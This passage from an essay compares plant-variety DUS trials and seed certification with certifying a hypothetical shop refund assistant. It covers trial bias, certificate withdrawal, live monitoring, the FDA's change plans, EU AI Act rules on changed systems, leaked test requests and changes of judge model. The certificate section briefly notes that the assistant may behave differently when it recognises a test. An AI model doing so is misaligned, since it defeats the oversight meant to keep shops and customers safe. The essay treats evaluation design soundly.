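Experts are supposed to narrow the choice of varieties mechanically, by filtering a spreadsheet. In practice they also relied on their knowledge of the industry, and they couldn't use varieties that had never reached Australia. One expert deliberately included any variety whose owner might object later. Another said trials don't always include a candidate's parents, and suggested including them might lead to fewer grants.

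Central testing also leaves room for personal judgement. European examiners stressed the importance of hands-on experience. In Australia, even a calibrated colour camera gives several matches, and the examiner picks the closest. MacDonald argues that new techniques can move a judgement to another step without removing it. With DNA tests, for example, someone still has to decide how much genetic difference is enough.

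These interviews are good evidence of where bias could enter a trial, but not of how often it changes a decision. MacDonald thinks the two systems probably reach different outcomes sometimes, but didn't compare their error rates. Central testing also costs more, and if breeders pay for it, the smaller ones are affected most.

### Choosing a tester for an AI model

A tester choosing requests for an AI trial has as much freedom as a Qualified Person choosing comparison varieties. A developer could pick a battery of requests with few sad stories, or compare its new version with an unusually bad old one. Having an outsider approve the plan in advance takes little effort and removes much of this freedom, so it seems a reasonable minimum even when the developer runs the trial.

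Developers know their systems best and can inspect the models' internal activity, but they benefit when their own systems pass. An outside company has less at stake, though it may hesitate to fail a client that could switch to another tester. A government institute such as the UK's AISI doesn't have that problem, but it could hardly test every shop's AI assistant.

AI testing could use a mixture of arrangements like New Zealand's, with the choice of who runs each test based on how serious the harm would be. The developer could measure how often replies open with an apology. An evaluator chosen by the test centre could measure the rate of forbidden refunds. For dangers that many products share, such as help with cyberattacks, a government institute could test the underlying model once, and other countries could accept its report.

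### Keeping a plant right

A breeder has to maintain a variety after the breeder's right is granted. Under Article 22 of the UPOV convention, an office may cancel the right if the variety is no longer uniform or stable. It may also cancel the right if the breeder doesn't pay the fees or doesn't supply the material or information the office requests to check the variety.

Cancellation differs from a declaration under Article 21 that the right was never valid. An office must make that declaration if the variety wasn't novel or distinct at the time of the grant. When the grant rested essentially on information from the breeder, the office must also make it if the variety wasn't uniform or stable at that time. A breeder who supplied the evidence therefore bears more of the risk that it was wrong.

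An AI certificate could use the same distinction. If a software update introduces a fault in March, the test centre should withdraw the certificate as of March. If the developer's own trial results were wrong, the certificate should be void from the start, which could help a shop seeking compensation for earlier losses. If the developer can no longer produce the certified version when asked, the certificate should end because nobody can check it.

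### Seed certification and control plots

Farmers sow descendants of the seed that the DUS examiners grew. Growers multiply that seed over several generations, and stray pollen or seed from another variety can contaminate any harvest. Many countries therefore certify seed separately. MacDonald explains that this certification covers the seed's health, purity and germination rate, and that in Europe the institutions that run DUS trials often do it too.

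The varietal purity required of seed depends on its generation. Under European rules, wheat seed must be at least 99.9 per cent true to variety as basic seed, 99.7 per cent in the first certified generation and 99.0 per cent in the second. Inspectors visit the growing seed crop, and the authority sows samples from seed lots in control plots beside a standard sample of the variety. By the off-type formula, a test that allows up to eight off-type plants in 4,000 would pass 98 per cent of lots that just meet the 99.9 per cent standard, but fewer than 1 per cent of lots that are 99.5 per cent pure.

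Some results from control plots arrive too late for farmers who have already sown the rest of the seed lot, but in time to stop growers from multiplying the same seed again.

Checking deployed instances is more like certification than like the DUS trial. The trial establishes once what a variety is like, and certification then checks lot after lot against that standard. Most of the faults that could make refund assistants differ arise after training: outdated instructions, a bug in the serving software, or a different model under the same name. The September 2025 fault in Anthropic's service and the six odd days of Claude Sonnet 5 were both changes of this kind, and a single trial beforehand would have missed them.

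AI systems need more frequent checks than seed does, because a provider can replace a model overnight, while a bag of wheat stays much the same between testing and sowing. But copying a model file doesn't degrade it, so there is no reason to relax the tolerance for later copies.

### Control plots for the refund assistant

The shop's order log records every decision, so a program can list all approvals made more than 30 days after delivery, and staff can check which goods were faulty. If the shop receives 200,000 forbidden requests a year (an invented figure), a 2 per cent error rate means about 77 wrongful approvals a week. The shop could investigate any week with 105 or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly once in fifteen years, and if the error rate rose to 3 per cent, the shop would have an 85 per cent chance of noticing in any one week.

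An alarm could mean that either the assistant or the customers have changed. People returning presents in January, for example, may be more persuasive. A control plot avoids this problem because the standard sample grows in the same weather as the new seed. Similarly, the shop could send recent requests, with personal details removed, to both the live assistant and a stored copy of the certified set-up. If both do worse than usual, the requests have become harder. If only the live assistant does, something in it has changed. With 5,000 requests to each, the comparison has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.8 percentage points.

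This works only if the provider keeps the certified version available. Otherwise, the shop can repeat a private set of tests every month. That would reveal many changes in the assistant, but the tests would gradually stop resembling what customers write.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

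*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 guidance also explains which changes still need a new application. The guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

A certificate for the refund assistant could include a similar plan. The developer might state that it will fine-tune the assistant every three months on recent messages, compare each new version with both the previous one and the one first certified, and release it only if the declared behaviours stay within their margins. The test centre would approve the margins and keep the private requests. The plan would spare the developer a full outside trial for every small update. It should name the kind of data, the training method and the largest permitted change in each behaviour, because a plan that is too broad could cover almost any change.

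So far few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of those plans, 72 per cent reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, including telling users about changes. Dabek and colleagues think that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back. Some manufacturers may also not have intended to change their devices. There is little experience yet of how well advance approval works.

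### Changed systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The refund assistant probably isn't one, but the Act's rules on changes are still a useful model. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Recital 128, a system should count as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new operating system, may affect its compliance.

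As with the FDA's plans, changes arranged in advance are exempt. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act kept this rule but postponed the high-risk obligations. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In late 2026, therefore, the rule on substantial modification is law but has not been tried in practice.

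CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses difficult cases, including a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported the project.) If the retailer also uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, that is likely a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Much depends on which changes the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

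In another case, a hospital uses four AI systems. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but it could make the alarm system less reliable, even though nobody has changed that system. The shop's assistant could have the same problem if another company updated the order-lookup tool it uses. The list of changes that trigger a retest should therefore include changes to anything that supplies the assistant with information.

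Under the Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a certificate from an approved outside body lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the outside body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

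For most listed uses, however, providers assess their own systems without any outside body, so there is no such certificate to withdraw. This gives them more freedom than an Australian Qualified Person, whose trial plan needs official approval.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, normally lasts three years, with yearly audits in between. But the auditors examine how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could pass every audit while its AI assistant's refund decisions gradually got worse.

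### A certificate for the refund assistant

The table shows what a certificate for the refund assistant might contain. All the figures are invented, and the limits on rates are 95 per cent confidence limits.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 7, with the hash of its weights and the precision at which they run |
| Serving set-up | Permitted serving software, two chip types, three regions, sampling settings, hashes of the website and app instructions, and the order-lookup tool's version |
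| Memory | Empty at the start of each conversation |
| Forbidden refunds approved | 13 in 650 trials, so below 4% |
| Permitted refunds refused | 20 in 650 trials, so below 5% |
| Customers' addresses disclosed | None in 30,000 trials, so below 1 in 10,000 |
| Differences between instances | None found among 50, but the trial would often have missed an instance with a 4% rate of forbidden approvals |
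| Conditions tested | English and Polish, conversations of one to twenty messages, reasoning on |
| Check on real use | 2.2% forbidden approvals in a 12-day live sample, against 2.0% in the trial |
| Trial details | Who ran and paid for the trial, the versions of the battery and judge model, and all earlier attempts |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the developer retires the version if that is sooner |

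The live sample is there because the assistant may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Twelve months is a judgement call. Customers find new tricks and the shop's products change, so old test requests gradually stop representing real ones. A certificate also needs rules for changes before it expires:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New instance built from the same files | Check the hashes and include the instance in routine monitoring |
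| Chip or serving software outside the permitted range | Partial retest: compare the new set-up with the old one |
| Small edit to the instructions | Partial retest of the refund behaviours |
| New refund policy | Full retest of the refund behaviours, with new situations |
| New language or tool | Partial retest in the new condition, including address disclosure |
| Planned fine-tuning within the approved limits | Developer compares the versions, and the test centre checks a sample |
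| Compression, retraining or any other fine-tuning | Full retest, including a comparison with the certified version |
| Alarm from the weekly count | Replay recent requests and find the cause |
| Disclosure of an address | Suspend the certificate until engineers have found and corrected the cause |

A small edit can have large effects, so the developer shouldn't decide which edits count as small. The test centre could require a partial retest after any edit, and a full retest if the partial one finds a change larger than the agreed margin. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake would have to run a few thousand requests, which is inconvenient but cheap.

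### Cost and speed

A British wheat breeder waits about two years for a decision, mainly because winter wheat takes most of a year to grow. A trial that long would be useless for many AI models. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.2, with another version in between.

Running the test requests takes much less time. Testing 50 instances with 500 requests each takes 25,000 conversations, comparing two versions with 10,000 requests each takes 20,000, and looking for disclosed addresses takes another 30,000. If each conversation lasted a minute and cost five cents (invented figures), and 100 ran at once, all 75,000 would take about 13 hours and cost $3,750.

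Human work is the slowest part of a trial. If a writer needs ten minutes for each new situation, 650 situations take about 108 hours, or roughly three weeks of full-time work. Writing the 30,000 needed to test for rare failures would take 5,000 hours, so the centre would have to adapt real customer messages or generate variations by computer, then check a sample by hand. The trial also has to run over at least ten days to catch changes in the service. A full trial in about a month seems realistic if the centre has a stock of unused situations.

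If a new version would cut forbidden approvals from 2.0 to 0.8 per cent, the shop makes about 200 avoidable wrongful refunds for each month it waits. When a new version corrects a serious fault, the test centre could issue a provisional certificate after a short trial and let a small share of customers use the new version while it finishes the full trial.

### When test requests leak

Anyone can read the wheat protocol, but this does little harm, because a breeder who selects plants for uniform ear colour gets wheat that really is uniform in that trait. Training can also give an AI model the behaviour being tested, if the model learns to refuse late refunds in general. But the model can instead learn the answers to particular test requests and handle similar ones no better than before. Even an honest developer may train on published test requests by accident, if they are in text collected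 from the internet.

The test centre can publish the definitions of the behaviours, the pass marks and some worked examples, and keep the actual requests private. Developers then know the standard they have to meet.

The centre will find it hard to keep its requests private if it sends them to a developer's servers, because the developer could store them and train the next version on them. To avoid this, the centre could run a deposited copy of the model on its own machines. If a developer refuses to deposit its weights, the centre should assume that requests can't be reused and write new ones for each trial.

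Comparing an assistant's results on old and new requests can reveal whether the old ones leaked into its training. Suppose it wrongly approves 1 per cent of requests from a published battery and 3 per cent from a fresh one, with 1,000 independent trials of each. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the fresh requests might be harder. To check, the centre can send both batteries to an older model whose training ended before the first battery was published. If that model does equally well on both, the new assistant has probably learned from the published requests, and only its result on the fresh ones should count.

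### Changing the test itself

UPOV warns that changing testing methods may significantly affect decisions, and asks for consistency when methods change. For example, in 2013 UPOV's experts noted that the moving-average calculation in its uniformity criterion, COYU, was too strict, and that very low probability levels, such as 0.1 per cent, were compensating for this. Using the same levels with the new spline calculation could have made the test too lenient, so statisticians worked out which levels would best reproduce the old decisions, according to UPOV. The experts also invited member countries to try the new software before adopting it, and agreed that the guidance should describe both versions while some offices still used the old one.

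A protocol change can be as simple as a smaller sample. The UK's *Field Pea and Pea DUS protocol* (2026) lists changes since the last version, including a cut from 350 plants to 100 for some characteristics. The effect depends on how many off-types are allowed at each sample size. Under UPOV's usual standard of 1 per cent off-types and 95 per cent acceptance probability, the limit would be seven off-types in 350 plants and three in 100. A variety with 5 per cent off-types would then pass less than 1 per cent of the time with 350 plants and 26 per cent of the time with 100.

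An AI test centre will probably have to change its methods more often, because providers update and retire judge models too. Before it switches judges, it should have the old and new ones score the same stored answers. Suppose the old judge finds a hint of an exception in 3 per cent of refusals and the new one finds it in 4 per cent. If the centre kept its old pass mark, unchanged assistants could start to fail.

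Adjusting the pass mark to reproduce the old decisions is reasonable if the new judge is only raising more false alarms. It would be a mistake if the old judge had been missing real hints, so people need to read the refusals on which the judges disagree. If the new judge is right, some existing certificates are too generous. The centre can correct those at renewal, but if the old judge had missed disclosed addresses, the centre should retest the affected assistants at once.
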